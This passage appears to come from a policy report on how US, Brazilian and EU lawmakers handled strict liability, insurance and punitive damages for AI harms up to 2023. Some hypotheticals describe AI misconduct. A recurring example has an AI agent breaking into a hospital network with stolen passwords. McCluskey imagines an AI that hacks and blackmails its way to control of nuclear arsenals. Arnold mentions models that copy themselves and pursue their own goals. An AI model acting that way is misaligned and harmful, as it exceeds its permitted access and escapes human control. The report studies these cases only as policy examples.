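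Two days later, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. As the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023) explains, a bill can pass this way only if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill.

The Congressional Record (2023) contains their whole exchange. Hawley spoke mainly about children but also described a man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot. He argued that lawsuits change how companies behave, and said Johnson & Johnson had stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued. This is the deterrence argument for liability, but he applied it to ordinary product harms and did not mention catastrophe.

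Hawley also overstated the problem when he told the Senate that parents could not go to court at all if a chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide. Yet he also said that all the company witnesses he had asked had told him Section 230 did not cover their AI. The Raine suit has since shown that parents can at least file such a case without a new statute.

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, first objected that the committee had not debated the bill or heard testimony about it. He also argued that the bill would endanger America's lead over China. American AI start-ups had attracted more than $38 billion of investment that year, he said, over 14 times as much as Chinese AI companies. He did not think it prudent to start "unleashing trial lawyers to sue the living daylights out of every technology company".

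Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured opening the courts to people harmed by big technology companies. Cruz replied that he was still open to using liability, but in a more targeted way. He agreed that Section 230 was too broad, and wanted companies to lose its protection when they censored lawful speech. He was therefore objecting to this bill, not to all liability for technology companies. His objection is also weak evidence of the other senators' views, because one objection was enough to stop the bill.

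*Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) confirms that Cruz made the objection. The bill never left committee, and *US S1993* (BillTrack50) lists it as dead from 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a broader framework for AI legislation. They mainly proposed that developers of sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent body, which would license and could audit them.

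The framework also included liability. Summarising this part at a hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal said that AI companies should be "held liable when their products breach privacy, violate civil rights, endanger the public" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). He also mentioned deepfakes, impersonation and hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. He wanted private rights of action, which would let victims sue for themselves instead of relying on officials to enforce the law.

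The framework was broad enough to cover a catastrophe, since a product that endangers the public could include a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But most of the harms Blumenthal listed were everyday ones. He did not say whether victims would have to prove negligence, or how a developer would pay for damage that exceeded its assets.

Liability was also easy to overlook among the framework's other proposals. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, summarised the licensing system, export controls, transparency rules and protections for consumers and children, but omitted liability. The senators hoped to turn the framework into a detailed bill by the end of the year but did not do so.

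### California's SB 294

The American proposal that dealt most directly with catastrophe was California's SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in September. It covered companies developing the industry's most capable models, which it would identify by the amount of computing power used in training.

*Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, an announcement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, warned that future models might make it easier to cause large-scale harm with biological or chemical weapons. The bill would require developers to disclose which risks they tested for and how they would respond to signs of danger. It also promised "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks".

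Wiener's office explained that strong liability would apply to those who failed to take appropriate precautions. That standard is close to ordinary negligence and differs from strict liability.

The proposal could still have improved on existing law. It covered malicious use as well as unintended harm, so the full statute could have confirmed that frontier developers owe a duty to guard against crimes by their users. Developers would also have had to disclose their safety plans, which could have helped courts decide which precautions to expect.

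But SB 294 was an intent bill, which California legislators use to set out a plan and collect comments before they write the full text. It could not move through the normal legislative process that year. Wiener planned to have a complete proposal ready in January 2024. His announcement did not mention insurance or punitive damages, and it did not specify who could sue or what they would have to prove.

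### Brazil's strict-liability bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the president of its Senate introduced in May, would make the supplier or operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for harm, in proportion to its part in that harm. For other systems, the supplier or operator would be presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise.

The bill classified systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk uses included recruitment, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and the operation of critical infrastructure. An agent that collects unpaid invoices from a hospital would probably not be high-risk, even if it could break into the hospital's network. The hospital would still benefit from the presumption of fault.

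The bill was less suited to catastrophic misuse. A supplier could escape liability by proving that the harm was entirely the fault of the victim or a third party. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist make a pathogen would probably rely on that defence, though the victims could reply that the model's weak safeguards had contributed to the harm. The bill neither required developers to carry insurance nor added punitive damages for near misses, so it would have done little about harms too large for a developer to pay for.

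Brazil's Senate had not passed the bill by the end of 2023, but other legislators could have copied its strict-liability clause for AI that year. They would have had to adapt the clause to cover frontier models regardless of their use.

### The Senate's forum and roadmap

The US Senate also set aside an hour to discuss liability. In autumn 2023 the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and three other senators held nine private meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. The sixth, on 8 November, was about privacy and liability. Schumer spent nearly all of his opening remarks on privacy, and raised liability as the question of when and how to hold AI companies accountable if they violate people's trust (Schumer 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*).

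*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the sixteen guests. They included the head of the trial lawyers' association, the head of a consumer technology trade group and a liability specialist from a legal research organisation. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Most of the discussion of liability was about Section 230, which many of the guests argued should not protect generative AI. But one guest, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Miller that the senators were also very interested in the choice between strict liability and negligence. They wanted to know how to divide responsibility when one company supplies the training data, another develops the model and a third builds the application.

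Jain said most people in the room agreed that liability should fall on whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm. This sensible principle would not settle the hospital's case, because the developer could have trained the agent not to use stolen passwords and the debt-collection firm could have supervised it. The principle also leaves open whether a company that did take reasonable steps should pay.

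The senators discussed catastrophe four weeks later, at a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by asking each of the seventeen guests how likely they thought doom was. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Miller's list of the topics discussed includes bioweapons, regulatory bodies and risk thresholds, but not liability. Nobody was a guest at both this forum and the earlier one on liability.

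The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their conclusions in a May 2024 roadmap that treated the two subjects separately. Under "Privacy and Liability", the roadmap noted that the varying autonomy of AI products makes liability difficult to assign, and encouraged Senate committees to "consider whether there is a need for additional standards" for holding developers and others accountable when consumers suffer harm.

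The roadmap's section on AI risks did not mention liability. It encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, and it asked committees to consider rules based on what a system can do. The senators were much more definite about spending, and wanted at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and development. Six months after the forum, they had neither chosen nor rejected any of the options for liability.

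### What was missing

The measures that governments adopted or agreed on for advanced AI in 2023 left existing tort law in place. None introduced strict liability or compulsory insurance for frontier developers, or punitive damages for near misses.

Of the four proposals that dealt with liability, only Brazil's bill included strict liability, and only SB 294 focused mainly on catastrophic harm from frontier models. None of the four included compulsory insurance for developers or punitive damages for near misses.

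## How far liability proposals had been worked out by the end of 2023

Governments may have left liability out of their 2023 measures because nobody had given them a proposal they could adopt. The British government gave a similar reason in March, writing that it was too soon to make decisions about liability.

A policy idea is mature enough for a government to adopt when it has:

- a stated principle, such as that developers should pay for the harm their models cause
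- an operative rule, which sets out who pays, for which harms and above what threshold
- draft legal text
- answers to the main objections
- people able to argue for it in government

Some of these marks matter more than others. Legislatures employ lawyers to write bills, so they can manage without draft text if the rule is clear, but they can do much less with only a principle.

### Scholarship before 2023

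Much of the older legal writing on AI was about narrow systems. For example, *Machines Without Principals* (2014), by the law professor David Vladeck, was largely about driverless cars. Vladeck argued for strict liability when such a car caused an accident that nobody could trace to a defect or human mistake. His rule would help an injured pedestrian, but it does not deal with harm too large for the manufacturer to pay for.

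Matthew Scherer's 2016 article *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* was closer to what a government needed in 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies with certified systems would have limited tort liability, while companies that sold uncertified ones would face strict, joint and several liability. Ball's 2025 proposal offers developers a similar bargain. Scherer's agency would have struggled to certify frontier models, since nobody knew how to make them reliably safe. Still, by 2023 an operative rule for strict AI liability had been in print for seven years.

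Strict liability also has a theoretical difficulty, described in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). The law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can control, and nobody can control a danger they cannot recognise. Strict liability, like negligence, might therefore not cover harm that no one could have foreseen. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not expect.

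Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* reported in October 2023 that scholars expected the First Amendment to protect much of what chatbots write. The law professor Eugene Volokh serialised a draft article on libel by AI models, and in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* he considered whether allowing such claims would lead to too many lawsuits. This work would help someone a chatbot had falsely accused of a crime, but not a hospital whose computers an AI agent had disabled.

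Writers on catastrophic risk discussed liability before AI became urgent, because some laboratories make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. An accident could cause far more deaths than any laboratory could pay compensation for. In 2016 the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed that the price of such research should include the risk to the public, for example through compulsory liability insurance. The same reasoning supports compulsory insurance for AI developers.

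The idea seems to have had little influence on tort scholars. When Filan asked Weil in 2024 about other catastrophic risks, Weil knew of nobody who had proposed using tort law for uninsurable risks. He said governments mostly rely on biosafety certification for dangerous laboratories. He added that if a laboratory could not afford insurance even with a large grant, its research was probably not worth the risk.

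### Proposals in the first half of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter included liability for harm caused by AI in its list of what AI governance should include. It did not specify whether this meant strict liability or negligence, or which companies would have to pay.

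A few weeks later, Muehlhauser (2023) included liability as item 11 of an unranked list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*. Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and sat on Anthropic's board. He wanted the law to clarify developers' liability for concrete harms, especially physical and financial ones, including those caused by careless security. He also wanted it to address frontier models that carry out actions, as the agent in the hospital example does. His three-sentence entry on liability did not say what the clarified law should be.

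Muehlhauser wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his twelve ideas was detailed enough to implement immediately, although experts had begun to draft details for most of them. This is good evidence that liability was underdeveloped in April 2023, but it is equally good evidence that licensing and model testing were too, because they were on the same list.

Hanson's *Foom Liability* appeared no later than 22 April, since a reader commented that day on *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI*, a blog post that mentions his idea. Hanson developed his proposal much further than Muehlhauser did, but he didn't set the two main numbers in his damages formula or say how much insurance developers should carry.

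Readers soon asked Hanson what would count as a near miss. He answered that it was any event in which one party hurt another in a way it had a duty to avoid, if an AI was involved and at least one of his eight conditions was present. This definition is easy to apply to the hospital, which suffered real damage, but it is slightly confusing because a "duty to avoid" harm sounds like negligence, while Hanson had proposed strict liability.

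On 29 June the blogger Peter McCluskey suggested, in a reply also called *Foom Liability*, that the most ambitious AI companies carry insurance for something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He worried most about a company that was overconfident about safety but would still respond to the cost of a medium-sized accident. Such a company might think its new model was harmless, while its insurer saw a 5% chance of the model starting a minor war. The insurer's premium would then restrain the company.

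McCluskey imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before someone shuts it down, with no clear harm to innocent people. He guessed that the penalty should be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. But if nobody was injured, there might be no one with grounds to sue, so a penalty of this kind would probably have to be a fine.

He also found it hard to say who should have to carry insurance. A copy of a leading model with published weights might be more dangerous than the original without being smarter, because reckless people would experiment with it. He gave rough probabilities for what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for such accidents.

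| Outcome | McCluskey's probability |
|---|---|
| Insurance requirements amount to a ban, but some risky projects evade it | 55% |
| Companies press ahead despite the cost | 20% |
| Development slows by a year or two and safety research increases | 10% |
| Only a handful of rich companies can afford to continue | 10% |
| Insurance requirements amount to a permanent ban | 5% |

McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%, but thought the policy worthwhile because the danger was so great. A sympathetic official could have learned a lot from his post but could not easily have turned it into a bill, since the outcome he thought most likely was a requirement that some developers would evade.

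### Proposals from October and November

Several organisations and researchers published more specific proposals in the autumn. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy on 24 October, recommended strict liability for developers whose models caused more than $100 million of tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries or destroyed property. It also recommended an explicit duty of care for anyone working on advanced general-purpose AI, and joint and several liability, so that victims could recover damages from the developer if a criminal who misused the model could not pay.

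The group argued that any detailed standard of care would be out of date within a few years. It also argued that if an AI system caused more than $100 million of damage, it was fair to assume that the developer had been careless. The first argument supports strict liability, but the second supports a presumption of carelessness, which, unlike strict liability, would let a developer escape liability by proving that it had been careful.

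The threshold also needed more work. The hospital in the earlier example lost $4 million, so it would have to prove negligence. If the same agent disabled 26 hospitals, the total would be $104 million, but the Center for AI Policy did not say whether to combine separate losses. It also did not propose compulsory insurance or otherwise explain how a developer would pay for damage beyond its assets. Still, the proposal was a recognisable rule with a specific threshold, and a legislature's lawyers could have resolved these questions.

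On the same day, prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which called on governments to hold frontier developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. This standard is close to negligence, which already applied in the United States, so although the paper lent prestige to the idea of liability, its proposal added little to existing law.

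A proposal from researchers concerned about pandemics was narrower and more detailed. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) recommended that developers who published a frontier model's weights, or failed to prevent their theft, be liable for any catastrophe the model contributed to, regardless of who caused it. Any developer that published weights would need insurance and would face severe criminal penalties for going without it.

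Under compulsory insurance, insurers would charge more for models that could do more damage, and nothing for models with no feasible path to catastrophe. Developers would have a reason to hire good outside testers, because a thorough evaluation would reduce the insurer's uncertainty and lower the premium. This answers the objection that a government would have to decide in advance which tests to require. But insurers would need to be able to judge the results, and in 2023 they had almost no experience of doing so.

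The researchers left lawmakers to define a catastrophe, but suggested a threshold of some fraction of the deaths or economic damage from Covid-19. Countries reported about seven million Covid-19 deaths, so a 1% threshold would be 70,000 deaths and a 10% threshold would be 700,000. The researchers also required evidence that the risk was known. That would make the rule fairer to developers but exclude unforeseen catastrophes, a problem that *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* had identified four years earlier.

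The broadest set of recommendations came from Mackenzie Arnold, head of strategy at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation. In a statement for the Senate forum on 8 November, Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, proposed strict liability for three kinds of harm:

- harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- harm from models that act on their own, for example by copying themselves elsewhere, altering themselves or pursuing their own goals

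Arnold defined the scope of strict liability by the type of harm, while the Center for AI Policy had defined it by the amount of harm. For weapons and infrastructure, he cited as precedent that Congress had made companies strictly liable for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. For models that act on their own, his reason was that courts might treat harm from an unexpected ability as unforeseeable and refuse to hold anyone liable, so he wanted Congress to make a person or company responsible.

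He also recommended joint and several liability, and limits on contracts that let rich developers shift liability to smaller customers. He argued that Congress should declare AI systems to be products and add a savings clause to any federal AI law, stating that the law does not displace state tort claims. The clause would have been useful even to a senator who opposed strict liability, because it would only have protected existing law.

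Arnold acknowledged that some questions were unsettled. If developers were liable for what criminals did with stolen weights but not with published ones, a developer could avoid liability by publishing its weights. If they were liable for both, open research might suffer. He suggested exempting smaller developers or letting developers apply for protection from liability. The pandemic researchers' proposal had covered both theft and publication, so it would not have encouraged developers to publish.

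The hospital example shows that much drafting remained. Arnold gave energy, elections and water systems as examples of critical infrastructure but did not say whether one hospital would count. It is also unclear whether an agent that breaks into a network while collecting a debt is pursuing its own goal or merely its user's. A bill would have needed definitions to settle both questions. It would also have needed provisions on insurance and near misses, since Arnold proposed neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages.

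These more detailed proposals came too late to influence President Biden's executive order or the Bletchley Declaration. Biden signed the order six days after the Center for AI Policy published its recommendations, and governments endorsed the declaration a week before Arnold's statement.

### Objections and replies

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Muehlhauser's list almost immediately. He opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for how people use it. *A few questions for policymaking in the age of AI* quotes his comparison with books and maps, which many criminals have used without their publishers being held liable. He would accept liability if the supplier could easily have prevented the harm, which is roughly what negligence law requires.

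In December, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the fullest reply to this kind of objection. *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (Wentworth, 2023) argued that liability would make safety tests matter. Wentworth expected AI companies to respond to a test that raised an alarm by adjusting the model until the alarm stopped, then releasing it. He argued that a company that had already lost expensive lawsuits over such models would be more willing to cancel a release.

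Wentworth suggested an organisation that would find people with claims against AI companies and provide them with lawyers. It might start with suits over hallucinations, deepfakes and fake reports that employees had written with AI. Such cases have little to do with extinction, but he hoped they would force companies to create safeguards with real consequences. He thought the courts were the obvious place to begin, so his plan did not need a new statute.

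One reader objected that the idea was like making Adobe liable when children use Photoshop to forge driving licences, and predicted that all legal image editors would become terrible. Another feared that companies would care more about avoiding lawsuits than about safety. A third expected AI companies to lobby against any extension of liability once they felt its effects.

Two days later, Wentworth answered the Photoshop objection in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*. He argued that if millions of people use a product, some will certainly misuse it, and only the manufacturer can make it safer for all of them. Liability would not ban the product. A railway that is liable for crop fires started by its sparks can pay the farmers and keep running if its trains are worth more than the damage. Adobe could likewise raise its prices slightly, or add software to detect forged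 licences.

That is persuasive for accidents but less so for deliberate crimes. One reader pointed out that a manufacturer can add a one-time safeguard against careless users, but criminals look for ways around it. A single crime could also bankrupt a company whose products do far more good than harm. Wentworth revised his position in response. Under his revised proposal, the manufacturer would still have to pay for deliberate harm but could sue the person who caused it, so it would bear only what that person could not afford.

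In December 2023, people were still working out in the comments of a blog how liability would apply to famous catastrophes. Another reader asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing. One reply estimated Boeing's liability at about $500 million by valuing each of the 3,000 deaths at $150,000, a typical life insurance payout. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, the total would be $30 billion.

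At the end of 2023, advocates of liability also disagreed about punitive damages. Wentworth thought they worked like a ban, because they could stop a company from selling a product even if its benefits exceeded its harms. He allowed a possible exception for common harms that lead to few claims. Hanson had justified punitive damages on similar grounds, so their views may have been closer than they appeared.

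### The timing of Weil's article

Weil's work might have resolved some of these disagreements, but he published it just after 2023 ended. He told Filan that he had known about AI risk for more than a decade and had regarded it as a technical problem. He taught tort law and mostly researched climate policy. In the summer of 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and was the only lawyer among its 15 to 20 fellows.

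The result was an 80-page article dated 13 January 2024. Weil (2024) wrote in a summary posted the next month, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the article took him about six months to research and write. He must therefore have started around July 2023, when the White House announced its voluntary commitments, and he was still working on it when Biden signed the executive order and governments met at Bletchley.

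Officials could have had a full legal analysis before the busiest part of the year if a tort scholar had started six months earlier, which may be the best single piece of evidence that liability proposals were immature. The work required an understanding of both tort law and catastrophic AI risk, which very few people had. When the researcher Nora Ammann shared Weil's work in *Post series on Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk*, a reader wondered whether people rarely discussed the idea because it was so obviously good.

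Even then, Weil told Filan that someone would have to explore how large a harm could be insured before his proposal was "fully ready to implement". He wanted the details worked out in advance so that legislators could act quickly if political interest in AI suddenly grew.

Van der Merwe and colleagues did not publish their first detailed study until May 2024, and Trout published his nuclear-style insurance scheme that September. He listed factors that might define the events it would cover, including the amount of damage, the type of technical failure and the people affected, but he did not choose a threshold. The Center for AI Policy had suggested $100 million almost a year earlier.

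### Which marks the proposals met

The table rates the 2023 proposals. In the last column, "partly" means that supporters had access to officials but did not make liability a priority.

| Proposal | Principle | Operative rule | Draft text | Answers to objections | Advocates in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Muehlhauser, April | Yes | No | No | No | No |
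| Hanson's *Foom Liability*, April | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| McCluskey's *Foom Liability*, June | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Center for AI Policy, October | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| *Managing AI Risks*, October | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, October | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
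| Arnold, November | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Wentworth, December | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

None of these proposals included draft legal text, and most came from people with no obvious way to reach legislators. The Center for AI Policy and Arnold came closest to a mature proposal, but both mainly proposed strict liability.

Compulsory insurance was less developed. Hanson, McCluskey and the pandemic researchers supported it, but only McCluskey suggested an amount, and none of them explained how a regulator would supervise the insurers. Punitive damages for near misses were the least developed, because they depended on a formula in a blog post that no lawyer had examined in detail. The immaturity of the proposals is therefore a convincing explanation for why the 2023 measures omitted near-miss damages, a fairly good one for insurance, and a weaker one for strict liability.

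### Comparison with testing and licensing

Governments sometimes acted before proposals were fully worked out. In April, Muehlhauser described model testing about as briefly as he described liability. He wanted strict safety tests, including some by an independent auditor "meeting certain criteria", but did not list the criteria. By the end of October, seven companies had promised the White House to test their models, and Biden had told NIST to write testing guidelines.

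Testing had some practical advantages. Companies were already doing it, and Muehlhauser could cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as an example. A company could also promise to test its models without any change in the law, while only courts and legislatures could make it strictly liable. But governments adopted testing before anyone knew which results should prevent a release, and they asked experts to work that out later.

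They could have done the same for liability. In his order, Biden asked the Commerce Department for a report on models with published weights, another subject on which experts disagreed. He could not change tort law by himself, but he could have requested a similar report on liability and insurance. That request would have needed only the principle, which was available from March onwards.

Licensing is a closer comparison for liability because it would also have needed a statute. The Center for AI Policy had worked out licensing in somewhat more detail than liability, proposing thresholds for which models needed a licence, a fast track for clearly safe systems, and close scrutiny of safeguards, security and dangerous capabilities. Blumenthal and Hawley also gave licensing priority over liability. Congress enacted neither in 2023, so the extra detail made little difference.

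In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, Wentworth thought that designing legislation was probably the main bottleneck in ambitious AI policy, including licensing and moratoriums. But he expected congressional offices to look for drafts once enough voters demanded action. On this view, detailed liability bills were scarce partly because political demand was weak. A senator who wanted strict liability for harm above $100 million could have given the Center for AI Policy's recommendation to the Senate's drafting lawyers and asked them for a bill.

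## Why the European Union set strict liability for AI aside

Unlike the United States, Europe had a full set of draft articles on strict liability for AI from 2020 on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered them, chose a milder rule and published its reasons. Its papers are the best record of why officials who had a detailed draft decided against strict liability.

### The European Parliament's draft

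The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and on 20 October 2020 it did, by 626 votes to 25. The request, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), includes a draft regulation that makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for any harm the system causes. The operator cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted on its own. The only general defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event beyond the operator's control.

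An operator is anyone who has some control over the system's risk and who benefits from running it. In the hospital example, that is the debt-collection firm. The term also covers a company that continuously shapes the system's features and supplies data and technical support, as a frontier developer does when it runs a model on its own servers. But the draft doesn't apply to such a developer if EU product liability law already covers it. A developer that only publishes its model weights would probably not count as an operator.

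The draft caps compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious non-physical harm that causes a financial loss. When one operation of a system harms several people, they share these amounts. If one operation killed a thousand people, their families would receive €2,000 each. If the agent that disabled one hospital had disabled 26 in a single operation, each would receive about €38,000.

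The draft would also have required operators of high-risk systems to hold liability insurance, but only enough to cover the capped amounts. Insurers could easily have supplied that much, and it would have ensured that victims of small accidents were paid, but it would have done almost nothing to deter a catastrophe. If an operator had a 0.1% chance each year of causing €100 billion in deaths and property damage, the expected harm would be €100 million a year, but the operator would expect to pay only €3,000 a year under the draft.

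The European Parliament foresaw events that would harm many people at once, and suggested that member states set up temporary compensation funds when losses far exceeded the caps. Its draft does not require operators to pay into these funds according to their risk, so the funds would help victims without improving deterrence.

For AI systems that are not high-risk, the draft presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can avoid liability by proving that it chose a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed all updates. National law determines how much the victim receives, so the EU caps do not apply. The hospital might therefore recover more if the system that attacked it were not on the high-risk list. It could recover all of its $4 million from a careless debt-collection firm, but at most €1 million under strict liability.

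In their draft, members of the Parliament left the list of high-risk systems for the Commission to write. This was a serious gap because the list would determine who was strictly liable and who had to insure. Otherwise, the draft was more complete than anything American legislators had in 2023. It specified who would pay, for which harms, up to what amount and with what defences.

### The Commission's three options

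After receiving a 2019 expert report on AI liability, the European Commission ordered three more studies, on national laws, economics and public attitudes, and held a public consultation. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three options.

Option 1 would make it easier for victims to prove their case under existing negligence-type rules:

- A court could order the company behind a high-risk system to disclose records that the AI Act would require it to keep. If the company refused, the court would presume that the records supported the victim.
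- If the company had broken a safety rule in the AI Act, the court would presume that this caused the harm the rule was meant to prevent.
- Victims of any AI system would not have to explain how the defendant's mistake led the system to do what it did.

Option 2 would add strict liability for businesses that operate certain highly autonomous systems in places where the systems could injure the public. The Commission gave self-driving vehicles and drones as examples. These businesses might also have to buy insurance. Option 3 would adopt option 1 immediately and require the Commission to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance later.

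The Commission estimated how much each option would raise insurance premiums and scored the options on their overall merits. The percentages in the table apply only to the part of liability premiums that covers AI.

| Option | Rise in AI-related premiums | Extra premiums per year, EU-wide | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lighter burden of proof | 15% | €5 million to €16 million | 24 |
| 2: option 1 plus strict liability | 25% | €9 million to €27 million | 21 |
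| 2, with compulsory insurance | 35% | €12 million to €38 million | Not scored separately |
| 3: option 1 now, strict liability reviewed later | 15% | €5 million to €16 million | 24 |

The Commission chose option 3. Options 1 and 3 scored the same because they would change the law in the same way at first, and the Commission described the choice between them as a political decision. It preferred option 3 partly because a promise to review strict liability met some of the Parliament's request.

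### Reasons against reversing the burden of proof

The Commission rejected two parts of the Parliament's draft, for different reasons. One was the rule that operators of ordinary AI systems must prove they were not at fault. Under that rule, the hospital would only need to show that the firm's agent had done the damage. The Commission's version would also require the hospital to show that the firm had been careless, for example by ignoring the agent's instructions for use. The court could then presume that this carelessness led to the break-in, unless the firm proved otherwise.

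The European Commission argued that fully reversing the burden of proof, or adopting an even stronger rule that defendants could not rebut, would depart too far from national laws, which generally require victims to prove their case. It wrote that this "puts into doubt" the "political feasibility" of both options. It also objected that victims of AI would be better protected than victims of other technologies, when it aimed to protect them equally, and that companies might be slower to adopt AI.

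Business opposition was another stated reason. Of the 86 business respondents who answered the question, 54 opposed shifting the burden of proof and 21 supported it. Elsewhere in the same document, the Commission wrote that liable companies' interest in keeping gaps in compensation "should not define public policy", but it evidently gave their views some weight because it wanted companies to adopt AI quickly.

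The concern about feasibility was a forecast based on little evidence from the governments that would have had to agree. Authorities from only five member states answered the consultation. The Commission then held a workshop to learn what the others thought, but the great majority would not say whether they supported the initiative.

The Commission's internal review board had criticised an earlier version of the assessment for not explaining why it left out the Parliament's full reversal, and the Commission expanded its explanation in response. Officials had evidently narrowed the options before fully justifying that choice, though this does not mean they invented the reasons afterwards.

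The Parliament had already drafted a strict liability rule, and one reason the Commission gave for dropping it was doubt that it could pass. This is fairly strong evidence for the political explanation. But the argument about equal treatment was one of principle, and would have applied even if every government had supported the rule.

### Reasons against strict liability

The Commission's main objection to strict liability was that nobody could yet define precisely which systems it should cover. Most of the systems it might cover were not on the market, so their risks, their safeguards and their operators' degree of control were still unknown. A vague definition would be especially troublesome if it came with a duty to insure, because a company would need to know whether it had to buy insurance before it could start selling.

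The Commission also thought the need for strict liability was unproven. If a lighter burden of proof was enough for victims to win compensation, strict liability would intrude unnecessarily on national law. Insurers also had too few records of AI accidents to set reliable prices. The Commission expected both matters to become clearer within a few years.

These arguments are mainly about the immaturity of the technology and the insurance market. The Commission could not have learned from more legal scholarship how often autonomous drones would injure people, though such scholarship might have produced a better definition of a high-risk system, which neither the Parliament nor the Commission had managed to write.

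Cost does not seem to have been a major obstacle. The Commission estimated that adding strict liability and compulsory insurance to option 1 would have raised premiums across the EU by a further €7 million to €21 million a year. European companies and individuals were already paying about €42 billion a year for general liability insurance. The consultancy Deloitte, which wrote the economic study for the Commission, concluded that combining a lighter burden of proof with strict liability and compulsory insurance would be best for all the groups it considered, including potentially liable companies. But few companies had answered Deloitte's surveys, and Deloitte had not tested a lighter burden of proof on its own.

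Politics also played some part. Among businesses, 59 opposed an EU minimum standard of strict liability that member states could make stricter, and 12 supported it. They were more evenly divided on a single standard for the whole EU, which 35 opposed and 28 supported. Of the 88 EU citizens who responded, 68 favoured a single standard. The European Commission cited the opposition of businesses when it explained its choice, and told its review board that option 3 respected "the constraints imposed by political feasibility".

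It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. The technical objections seem to have been important, since option 2 lost its three points on legal certainty, proportionality and consistency with other laws. But the scores were officials' own judgements on a scale from -5 to 5, and option 2's efficiency score is a point lower in an annex than in the main table. A Commission keen on strict liability could probably have justified a short list that started with drones and self-driving vehicles.

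### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, based on option 3. The proposal would have given member states two years to put the directive into national law, and the Commission another five years before it had to review the case for strict liability and compulsory insurance. Even if the directive had become law at the end of 2023, that review would not have been due until about the end of 2030.

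In 2023 legislators mostly put off work on the proposed directive while they negotiated the AI Act. The European Commission had taken the directive's definitions from the draft Act and tied its disclosure rules to the records the Act would require. Legislators could not easily settle which records a victim could demand to see while they were still deciding which ones companies had to keep. As a result, the EU's only liability bill written specifically for AI made little progress in the year when governments were most active on AI.

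The wait also left the directive out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Commission proposed it, and negotiators spent much of 2023 adding rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. In September 2024, the law professor Philipp Hacker recommended in a study for the European Parliament that the liability directive cover such models too.

The Commission instead announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. It explained that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and said it would consider whether to try another approach. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the directive, called the decision a strategic mistake and blamed industry lobbying. Others in the Parliament had wanted to drop the directive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was preparing another committee's opinion, had called it premature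 and unnecessary.

The directive's withdrawal is further evidence that politics mattered. It contained neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, and the Commission had designed it to be acceptable to governments and businesses, but it still could not attract enough support. Some opponents also had a substantive objection. The EU had by then adopted the AI Act and a new law on defective products, and they reasonably questioned whether it needed a third law.

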